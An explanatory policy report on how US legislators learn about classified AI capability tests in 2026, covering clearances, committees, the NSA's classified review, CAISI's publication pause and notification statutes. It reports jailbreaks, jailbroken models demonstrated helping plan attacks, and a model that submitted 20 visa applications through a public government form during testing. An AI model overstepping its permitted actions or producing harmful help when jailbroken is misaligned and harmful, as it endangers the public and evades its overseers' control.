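# How legislators get accurate information about classified AI capabilities and government AI tests

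## What is secret about AI capabilities, and which legislators may see it

Governments now test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, often before the public can use them, and some intelligence and military agencies have begun to use the same models. Officials keep much of this secret, but legislators still have to vote on the budgets and laws involved. For the secret part, they depend on briefings from the agencies and companies they oversee.

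Congress began to insist on being told about secret programmes in the 1970s, after the press disclosed intelligence abuses from years when Congress had done little oversight, according to *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff. The committees and access rules that grew out of that period now largely determine which legislators hear about secret AI capabilities.

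### Classification, clearances and need to know

Classified information is information that a government restricts, by law or order, to people with a clearance and a need to know. In the United States, Congress has legislated on some aspects of classification, but presidents usually decide by executive order who may classify information, what levels exist, who gets access and when material becomes public, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains. The main order is the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The agency where information originates chooses among three levels based on the harm disclosure would do: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret.

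A clearance is an official decision that a person is eligible for information up to a given level. Under the White House's *Access to Classified Information*, a 1995 executive order, an employee must also have a need to know, which roughly means that the person's work requires the particular material. Two tighter restrictions can also apply. A compartment restricts one programme to named people, whatever clearance others hold; intelligence agencies label such material Sensitive Compartmented Information, or SCI. A special access programme, usually military, has access limits beyond those of its classification level. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance may therefore have no right to know that a compartmented AI test exists.

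Members of Congress don't need a security clearance because their constitutional office gives them access to classified information, according to *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. They must still have a need to know, and in practice a committee seat counts as one. A member's access depends largely on committee assignments, which party leaders control, according to ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023). House members, unlike senators, must also swear a secrecy oath before they see anything classified.

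Staff do need clearances, and few are available. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) gives the limits. A representative may have two cleared aides, but nobody in a representative's personal office may have access to SCI. A senator may also have two, or three if the senator sits on certain panels such as Armed Services, and may ask the majority or minority leader for a waiver. Committee staff have separate rules, and the chair decides which positions require a clearance. So after a compartmented briefing on an AI model, a representative may not discuss it with any aide in her own office. If she wants expert help, she needs cleared committee staff, who work for the chair or the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party). POGO argues that the shortage of aides with high enough clearances weakens oversight generally, since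 members rely on staff to read the material and brief them.

### The committees and the Gang of Eight

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence oversee the intelligence agencies. The armed services committees set policy for the Defense Department, and the appropriations committees fund it along with the rest of the government. Federal law groups the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers as the "defense committees", which oversee sensitive military activities. The intelligence and defense committees both oversee the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, because it is an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department. The Congressional Research Service notes that each chamber reserves seats on its intelligence committee for members of its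 defense committees, so that at least a few people serve on both.

The homeland security committees oversee the Department of Homeland Security, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. The Senate committee also oversees the running of government as a whole, and the reporting rules for special access programmes reflect this wider role. The Secretary of Defense reports yearly on the military's programmes to the defense committees, under the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* section. Most civilian departments with such programmes report instead to the committees that oversee them, as well as to Senate Homeland Security and House Oversight, under the U.S. Code's *Title 50*.

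None of these usually oversees the government's main civilian AI testers, who work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department. NIST answers chiefly to the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee. Different legislators can therefore have jurisdiction over a finding about the same AI model, depending on which agency ran the test.

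The president may limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions (US government activity meant to influence events abroad without the government's role being apparent or acknowledged) to the Gang of Eight: the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the two senior members of each intelligence committee. The four committee leaders are known as the Four Corners, and by custom they hear about other sensitive intelligence activities. Neither group was designed with tests of commercial software in mind. Testing a company's model is not itself a covert action, so the covert action statute does not entitle anyone to hear about it.

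Each committee's rules determine whether other members can see the documents it holds, so the same AI finding may be easier to read at one committee than at another. At House Intelligence, the chair decides after consulting the ranking member, and may refuse access, offer only a briefing, or grant partial or full access. The committee also decides whether the visiting member may bring cleared staff or take notes, and the executive branch can ask for limits. House Armed Services has more open written rules, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. They are meant to ensure access for any representative who asks and has a need to know.

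### What a test of an AI model involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do under stated conditions.

DualChem is a simple example. The company Scale AI released it in October 2026 under a partnership with the Commerce Department's testers. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*; one might concern how to synthesise a protein. Experts selected the questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally right about half the time. The best scored roughly 67%. Scale does not make the data public, because models learn from widely circulated tests and then score well because they have already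 seen the questions.

Any such score depends partly on how hard the testers tried. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing power and retries. Suppose a model solves a hacking task on three attempts in ten. Testers who allow one attempt will report a 30% success rate, while testers who allow ten independent attempts, and can recognise a success, will find at least one about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>). Both figures are correct for the same model. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will also look weak on a test of dangerous skills, so developers frequently give government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports.

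### Who tests, and on what terms

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the testing unit at NIST. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in June 2025 out of the US AI Safety Institute. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*). Most documents about the unit still call it CAISI.

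By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It gets the models through voluntary agreements, first with OpenAI and Anthropic and since May 2026 also with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements provide for tests before and after release and allow work in classified settings. Specialists from other parts of government take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the NSA among its founding members. CAISI's own mandate is narrower than this membership might suggest, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the lead on "unclassified evaluations".

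The NSA handles the classified work. Its Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which the NSA's page now calls the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, works with companies to protect AI in national security systems and the defence industry. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the NSA's director also decides which models meet a classified threshold of cyber capability and therefore count as "covered frontier models". Companies take part in that review voluntarily.

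The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British science and technology ministry, also tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It is much larger than CAISI, which receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

All three depend on the companies' goodwill. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to join. Testers in such a system probably also have reason to be careful about what they tell legislators, since a developer that dislikes the result can decline to take part next time.

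### Four kinds of hidden information

People tend to call all of this secret, but the word covers four situations, and a different person controls the information in each.

An agency's own AI systems and uses are the most familiar case, because they resemble any other intelligence or weapons programme. For example, Defense One (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that the NSA has been trying out versions of Anthropic's Mythos model. Officials told the newspaper that the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and assessing how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The agency, under the president, controls access to such work because it classifies it and can put it in a compartment. The natural remedy is a legal duty to report to the committees that oversee the agency. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany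 S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains one such proposed duty, which would require the Director of National Intelligence to report any novel use of AI to the intelligence committees before deployment.

In classified tests of commercial models, the government keeps its standards secret, though customers may already be using the model. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that both the benchmarks and the thresholds in the new federal review are classified, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that the NSA's director makes the decision on each model. A duty to report "intelligence activities" may not cover these tests, since checking a company's product is arguably not an intelligence activity. A remedy would have to specify that Congress receives the test results and name the committees that get them. It would also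 have to cover the method, because a legislator learns very little from hearing that a model crossed the threshold if she isn't allowed to know where the threshold is.

Testers also handle material that belongs to the developer, such as a model with its safeguards off, details of its design and training data, or the results of the company's own attacks on it. Nondisclosure terms can protect this material even if it isn't classified. A security clearance or a seat on an intelligence committee doesn't give a legislator access, because the company and the agency lawyers who interpret the agreement control release. The Congressional Research Service found that the earlier NIST agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency on testing. A committee can ask the company directly or issue a subpoena, but writing an exception for legislators into the agreement before testing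 begins would be simpler.

The last category is unclassified material that officials do not publish. One example is the White House's framework for reviewing models, which The Next Web describes as neither classified nor public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unreleased in September. Some of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who were briefed on White House meetings and then spoke to reporters, as in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CAISI's results are a less clear example. In June 2026 officials told the unit to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was not total, since NIST has since listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that same month. No secrecy law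 keeps this kind of material from Congress. Political officials choose to withhold it, and Congress can demand the document, require publication by statute or attach conditions to the budget.

A single test can involve all four. CAISI might receive an unreleased model under a nondisclosure agreement, NSA staff might run it against a classified benchmark, someone might write an unclassified summary without publishing it, and an intelligence agency might then adopt the model for its own operations. A legislator who asks the wrong office about such a test can get a truthful answer that doesn't help. For example, the Commerce Department could truthfully say that its summary contains no classified information, but a member who needs the benchmark result still wouldn't have it.

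### What makes a briefing accurate

Access only gets a legislator into the room. An accurate briefing is one that is true, complete on what matters, timely and understood.

A briefing is true if its statements match the underlying record. It is complete on what matters if it leaves out nothing that would change a reasonable listener's conclusion, which requires much less than telling everything. A briefing on the DualChem results could be true but incomplete. An official could accurately report that the best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly, but omit Scale's finding that models answered in most cases even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. A legislator deciding whether to rely on companies' safeguards would want to know that finding more than the score.

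Information is timely if it arrives early enough to affect the decision at hand. If a committee is warned about a model's hacking ability only after the model's release, the warning may shape the next law, but it comes too late for any decision about that release. Legislators have understood a briefing if they can explain afterwards what the finding means and how sure the testers are of it. AI test results are harder to understand than many other secrets. A member who hears that a model scored 67% needs to know what a novice and a trained chemist would score, how many attempts the model had and whether its safeguards were on. Under the House rules, she may have to work that out without an aide.

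Documented failures in intelligence and weapons oversight can be sorted by which of these four conditions was not met, and different failures need different remedies. An investigator who compares a briefing with the files can catch a false statement or a serious omission. Late notice calls for a deadline set in law. Neither measure does much to help a member who had no one with her who could explain a benchmark.

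## What Congress is told about government AI tests in 2026

The executive order behind the government's classified AI tests, which President Trump signed in June 2026, does not mention Congress. Since then, legislators have learned about the tests mostly from news reports and from the companies whose models the government examines. Several have written to officials to ask for more information.

### Executive Order 14409

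Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models perform advanced cyber tasks, and to design a voluntary framework for companies to submit models to that process.

In outline, a review under the order begins when a developer approaches the government with a model it is still building. Officials assess the model on classified benchmarks, and the NSA's director decides whether it crosses the threshold. Before deciding, the director consults the president's science adviser, the head of CISA, and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The developer of a covered frontier model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such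 as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer a week and still follow the framework. The period counts back from the release to trusted partners, although some press accounts say it counts back from the public release. A committee that wanted to raise concerns before the partners got the model would therefore have thirty days at most, and only if someone told it the review had begun.

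The order lets officials share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it has no similar provision for legislators. It doesn't require anyone to tell a committee which models the NSA has tested, which ones crossed the threshold or whether the threshold has changed. It also doesn't forbid officials from telling Congress, and agencies must carry out the order consistently with existing law. The committees that oversee the NSA can ask for the results if they know there are tests to ask about.

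Other committees are in a weaker position. The order doesn't name the Commerce Department among the bodies that decide on each model, though NIST's director has a say in designing the process. Senate Commerce and House Science, which oversee NIST, may therefore find that the agency they know best can't explain why a particular model crossed the threshold. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so it excludes tests of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

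Congress often uses the budget process to question new programmes, but may have little chance to do so here. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order relies on money Congress has already appropriated and doesn't make clear what resources the benchmarking needs. Agencies that can start work with existing funds don't have to justify it to the appropriations committees beforehand.

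### What CAISI stopped publishing

Until June, CAISI's public reports gave every legislator, and even aides without a clearance, some idea of what government testers were finding. For example, its evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025 and May 2026, compared them with American models and described their security weaknesses.

Descriptions of the June pause, which *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 9 June, are broad. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) refers to reports that officials directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings from frontier model tests. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) describes a request to stop issuing public reports of model assessments. Both rely on press accounts, and neither cites a written instruction.

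The assessment of GLM-5.2 was one exception to the pause. Another came in July, when CAISI and UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, according to a letter from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026). Both exceptions concern Chinese models, so officials most likely stopped routine publication but still allowed some reports on foreign competitors.

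Even those reports seem to have become narrower. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Representative Ro Khanna, who signed the committee Democrats' letter, cited reporting that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models omit this subject and that the unit had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

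Legislators may have lost less information about American models from the halt than it first appears, because CAISI's early agreements with the models' developers did not provide for public results. But by November CAISI seems to have stopped publishing more generally. The Associated Press reported without qualification in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) that the center had stopped publishing its research.

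Congress has also had no long-term head of CAISI to question. In April the administration removed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, four days after he took over. According to Khanna's letter, many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Burns's former employer. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

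Control of the unit had meanwhile been moving towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing *The Information*, reports that in about April Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with Commerce. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

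Supporters of the change told the Associated Press that it could bring the unit more prominence and money, while critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. The change also complicates oversight. Kratsios and Cairncross hold posts that require Senate confirmation, and committees can call them to testify. But presidents of both parties have resisted handing over advice from inside the White House, and a committee may have more trouble getting a draft evaluation from there than from a science agency.

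### The framework that only companies have seen

The 60-day deadline for the framework fell on 1 August. Two days later the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not say what was in it or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

On 4 August officials went through the framework with a group of companies in Washington. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among them. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that officials said they would not release the document (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). The officials were also planning a public event to promote it.

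The administration has given very little explanation for keeping the framework private. The framework is supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners, and it isn't classified. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that unclassified material is not necessarily something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone. That answer treats release as a matter of discretion but doesn't explain the decision. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the document private.

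Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Companies complained that firms officials had not briefed might stay out of the reviews because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to. If so, keeping the framework private could reduce what the government learns, and therefore what it could tell Congress.

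### What Budd, Warner and Khanna asked for

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. He supported the NSA's new role but asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open results would help the United States compete with China, because they help American researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He set no deadline and did not ask for a separate report to Congress.

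Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four other Democratic senators made a much more detailed request on 4 August. Their letter, included in the Office of Senator Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), concerns an episode in which much depended on a finding that few people have seen.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a national security concern it did not disclose. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut both models down for everyone. After private negotiations between officials and the company, some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted all the controls on 30 June. According to the senators, the administration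 later described the concern as a narrow finding about a jailbreak, which is a method of getting a model past its safeguards. Almost every model has some jailbreaks, so a legislator would need to know how serious this one was to judge whether a worldwide shutdown made sense.

Commerce had used export controls, a power that Congress delegated to the executive branch, and the senators argued that Congress was therefore entitled to full information about how officials used it. They asked for answers to nine points within 30 days, in an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary. Among other things, they wanted to know:

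- what standards officials use to decide that a model is a national security risk, and which officials decide;
- which legal powers they rely on, including when they informally press a company to change a model;
- how they distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk;
- whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, and how a company can challenge a decision.

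Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He asked for the specific reasons for the leadership changes, the removal of documents and the block on publication. He also asked how the department would respond to Kimi K3's weaknesses, how it would measure the risks of Chinese models while CAISI lacked a permanent director, and whether CAISI would keep testing those models for propaganda. He wanted answers by 1 September.

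The members did not request the classified result of a particular test in any of the three letters. They were still trying to establish what the rules were and who applied them. They also had little power to compel answers, because a letter is only a request, and Warner and Khanna, as members of the minority party, could not issue a subpoena on their own. The Associated Press' November account mentions the questions from Congress but no answer to them, and the White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the unit.

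### Briefings from the companies

Officials sometimes brief legislators on individual models. In the spring, Warner told *Politico* that NSA director General Joshua Rudd had briefed him and Senate Intelligence Committee chairman Tom Cotton on Anthropic's Mythos, according to GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*. Warner gave no details. The briefing places him among the best-informed members of Congress on this subject, but in August he was asking the administration what standards it used.

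Companies have given more of the publicly known briefings. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic separately gave classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The companies covered their newest cyber-capable models, what these meant for critical infrastructure, and a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had held several such briefings with House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it briefed congressional staff regularly.

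On 13 May, Anthropic gave members of the same committee a closed-door live demonstration of Mythos finding and reasoning through software vulnerabilities. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the session was led by Logan Graham, from the company team that attacks its own models to find dangers, and Josh Tilstra, who works on national security policy. The committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, could not attend, nor could the chair or the senior Democrat of its cybersecurity subcommittee. Committee Democrats separately requested a classified briefing from the company.

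A developer can tell legislators how it built a model, what its own testers found and when it plans to release the model. A live demonstration proves that the model can do something at least once, which may be more convincing than a page of scores. At a different briefing in April, members saw how jailbroken models could help someone plan a bombing or a school shooting. Representative August Pfluger said afterwards that what a few typed questions had produced was "very scary".

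But one success is weak evidence of how reliably a model performs. A company that runs its own demonstration can choose a task the model does well, and the audience may never hear about failed attempts. Representative Andy Ogles said most of the tools in the April demonstration were easy to get, so outsiders could at least repeat much of it. They couldn't do that with Mythos in May, because Anthropic was withholding the model from general release.

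Anthropic also had a stake in what members concluded. It was in a legal dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and members asked about the dispute at the demonstration. Afterwards a committee aide said the session had reinforced the urgency of getting the most advanced American models to federal agencies. That conclusion may well be right, but it would also help Anthropic sell its products. But a developer that fears restrictions has reason to play down the same abilities it would emphasise to a customer looking for a powerful security tool.

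Agencies can answer some questions with more authority than a company can, including two that members asked at the May session: whether the government was using Mythos and where CISA stood. A developer is also not a good source for the government's own findings. Officials may tell it how its model did on the classified benchmark, but it would need their permission to pass a classified result to a legislator. It also can't report its rivals' scores unless officials have shared them. A committee that hears from OpenAI and Anthropic separately gets two accounts based on different tests. Only the government testers are in a position to compare the models on the same test.

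### The arguments over secrecy

Some of the secrecy protects the tests. A hacking benchmark would lose its value if it leaked, as would the DualChem questions. Hickok, who opposes much of the order, accepts that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Publishing results can also help criminals, for example by showing them which freely downloadable models will write exploits on request.

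Confidentiality may also persuade companies to take part. A developer that shares an unreleased model risks losing trade secrets to a competitor or a foreign spy, and it can decline under a voluntary system. The order therefore provides for nondisclosure terms and intellectual property protection. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could become a target for attackers, which is a reason to limit the number of copies.

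Critics reply that secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders who can't see the threshold can't tell whether officials set it sensibly or apply it equally to every company. Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish at least some of their criteria and leave records that courts and independent experts can review. Warner and his colleagues also argue that customers who can't predict when Washington will restrict an American model may choose a Chinese one.

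These arguments are partly about different information. The case for hiding test questions from the public is strong, but it gives little reason to withhold a model's score and the threshold from the intelligence committees, which already receive secrets about covert action. Leaks remain a concern, since each additional reader adds some risk and a company may trust the NSA more than it trusts Congress. But a committee can learn that a model exceeded the threshold, and by how much, without seeing the questions.

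The framework's secrecy is harder to defend. The framework sets out how companies and the government are to deal with each other, and officials have already shown it to a group of competitors. The Kimi K3 report also suggests that the administration considers some findings about hacking ability safe enough to publish. That makes it harder to argue that Congress can't have similar findings about American models, at least in classified form.

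### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn the White House set up several new arrangements for AI oversight. As press and legal accounts describe them, none includes a regular report to Congress.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Trump said it would include internal and external reviews of the companies' work. By November his administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises. Such audits could be very useful to a committee, but a voluntary agreement between the president and the companies doesn't by itself entitle Congress to see them.

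The executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence", signed the same day, gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition of AI and send it to the president. Arnold & Porter notes that the order doesn't say whether the proposal will become public. Only Congress can change the definition in statute, and a new definition could widen or narrow every law that uses the current one, including any duty to report on AI.

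Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). *Politico* reported that several influential Republican senators had not heard about the plan beforehand, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. The group has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models, so its report is due in February 2027 at the earliest. The report will go to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

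Scott Kupor, one of the Force's vice chairs, has said that the government should not just wait for companies to vouch for their own work. In an interview described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that independent auditors could report to corporate boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance. This would give the executive branch better evidence than it has now, but legislators would benefit only if officials or the companies shared the findings with them.

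On 9 October the Force told Axios that AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The Force called the new rule a national security obligation but named no penalty for companies that fail to comply (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

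In the case that prompted the rule, Anthropic had told the State Department the day before that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government form during testing. Nineteen dated from August and one from May, so the department learned of the earliest about five months later. The reported charter asks the Force to consider making notification a legal requirement, but companies would still be notifying the executive branch. Congress would have to pass a law requiring that it be notified too, to be sure of hearing about the next incident.

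## Deciding when legislators must be told: the law on covert and classified programmes

Congress has already written laws on when it must be told about other secrets. Since 1974 it has required presidents to report covert actions, and it later added rules for secret military programmes and cyber operations. Each law creates a notification duty, a legal obligation on the executive branch to tell named legislators about a specified event within a specified time. Most also contain an escape clause that lets officials tell fewer people or leave something out. The history of these laws shows which wordings officials have managed to get around.

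### The general duty to inform the intelligence committees

Section 3091 of Title 50 requires the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are still planning. Section 3092 gives the Director of National Intelligence and agency heads a matching duty for all intelligence activities except covert action, which has its own rules.

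Under a 2017 directive that the Congressional Research Service describes, each agency has a lot of discretion to decide which of its own activities are reportable. The directive's examples of reportable activities include operations that put lives at risk, potentially pervasive failures of a collection system, and new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier ones. The agency generally has 14 days to notify the committees in writing, but that period starts when the agency makes a "final determination" that the activity is reportable. An agency that took three months to decide could therefore report after three and a half months and still meet the deadline.

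The statute also does not fully define "intelligence activity". The U.S. Code (2015) specifies only that the term includes covert actions and financial intelligence activities. If the NSA began using an AI model to collect intelligence in a new way, the directive's example about new techniques would probably cover that use but not the agency's tests of companies' models.

Section 3092 limits the duty to inform the committees to what is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods or "other exceptionally sensitive matters". The Congressional Research Service notes that the covert action statute has the same wording. But Section 3091 stops officials from arguing that briefing the committees would itself be an unauthorised disclosure. When a matter is sensitive, agencies have often briefed only the Four Corners, in many cases orally. No statute or committee rule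 provides for this, but committee leaders have reportedly accepted it.

### How notice of a covert action works

Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must determine in a written finding that a covert action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the president may decide first, but officials must record the decision at the time and complete the written finding within 48 hours. The deadline for telling Congress is separate.

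The finding must name every agency that will take a significant part and specify whether outsiders, such as foreign governments or private companies, will too. It can't authorise anything illegal or, apart from the 48-hour emergency allowance, anything that has already happened. Agencies may not spend money on the action until the president issues the finding.

The president must then report the finding in writing to both intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the action starts. The same procedure applies to any significant change and to any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding.

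The president can limit this notice to the Gang of Eight by determining that the limit is "essential" because of "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The president must still tell the eight before the action starts and give them written reasons for the restriction. Within 180 days, the president must either give every member of the two committees access to the finding or send the Gang of Eight a new statement of reasons. Each new statement starts another 180 days, so a president can keep a finding restricted for years.

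The president may also give no notice beforehand. The statute then requires him to "fully inform" the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he didn't tell them earlier. It doesn't define "timely". The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* notes that a president who skips the Gang of Eight must afterwards tell both full committees, so he gains time but apparently loses the option of telling only a small group.

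Congress has no veto over a covert action, and Senator Howard Baker had a provision put into the 1980 law to make that clear. Members who object can complain to the president or try to cut off funding. The CIA usually pays for a new covert action from a reserve fund that Congress refills each year. The Gang of Eight could urge the committees not to refill it, but they would have to tell their colleagues about the action to do so.

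### Special access programmes and cyber operations

The military has separate rules, under which information goes mostly to the defense committees. Under the U.S. Code, the Defense Department can't start a special access programme until 30 days after notifying those committees. It must also tell them at least 14 days before it changes a programme's classification or makes classified details public, unless exceptional circumstances prevent this. The duty to submit yearly reports on each programme's cost and progress ended on 31 December 2021, according to a note in the Code.

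The Secretary of Defense can waive the requirement to include particular information in these reports if including it would harm national security. These "waived" programmes are among the government's most closely held. The secretary must still give the omitted information, and a justification, to the chair and ranking member of each defense committee, which is at most 12 people even counting the appropriations subcommittees separately. The waiver clause doesn't mention the 30-day wait, so on a plain reading the committees must still be told of a waived programme's existence before it begins.

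In 2022 Congress added a rule for parts of the government that the other special access laws don't cover. Under the U.S. Code, they must notify the four party leaders in Congress, wait 30 days, and brief those leaders before spending any money. The rule doesn't require them to tell anyone else in Congress, so the committee that oversees the agency may hear nothing.

The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation". To qualify, an operation must be one that the armed forces carry out to achieve a cyber effect against a foreign terrorist group, or against a country with which the United States is not in hostilities or has not acknowledged being in them. It must also meet one of several tests of risk, such as a medium or high chance of political retaliation or of unwanted detection. The secretary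 can add other operations. Because the department makes the risk assessments, it largely controls whether the 48-hour rule applies. A low-risk operation should still come up at a quarterly briefing to the same committees.

Whether legislators must be told about an operation often depends as much on how officials label it as on its risk. "Traditional military activities" are exempt from the covert action statute, even when the military hides the American role. In 2018 Congress classed clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities, partly to give the Defense Department more latitude, so they don't need a presidential finding. In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee had accused the department of applying a similar label, "operational preparation of the environment", to intelligence gathering that had only a slight connection to a distant, theoretical military operation.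 As a result, the intelligence committees often didn't see the activity, and the defense committees couldn't be expected to oversee something outside their jurisdiction.

| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence activities (50 U.S.C. 3091 and 3092) | A significant activity, planned activity or failure | Intelligence committees | "Fully and currently"; by directive, generally 14 days after the agency decides it is reportable | "Due regard" for sensitive matters; by custom, notice to the Four Corners only |
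| Covert action (50 U.S.C. 3093) | The president approves a finding, a significant change or a significant undertaking | Intelligence committees | As soon as possible and before the action starts | Gang of Eight only, or no prior notice and a report "in a timely fashion"; "due regard" clause |
| New special access programme (10 U.S.C. 119) | The department plans to start it | Defense committees | 30 days before the start | None for the waiting period |
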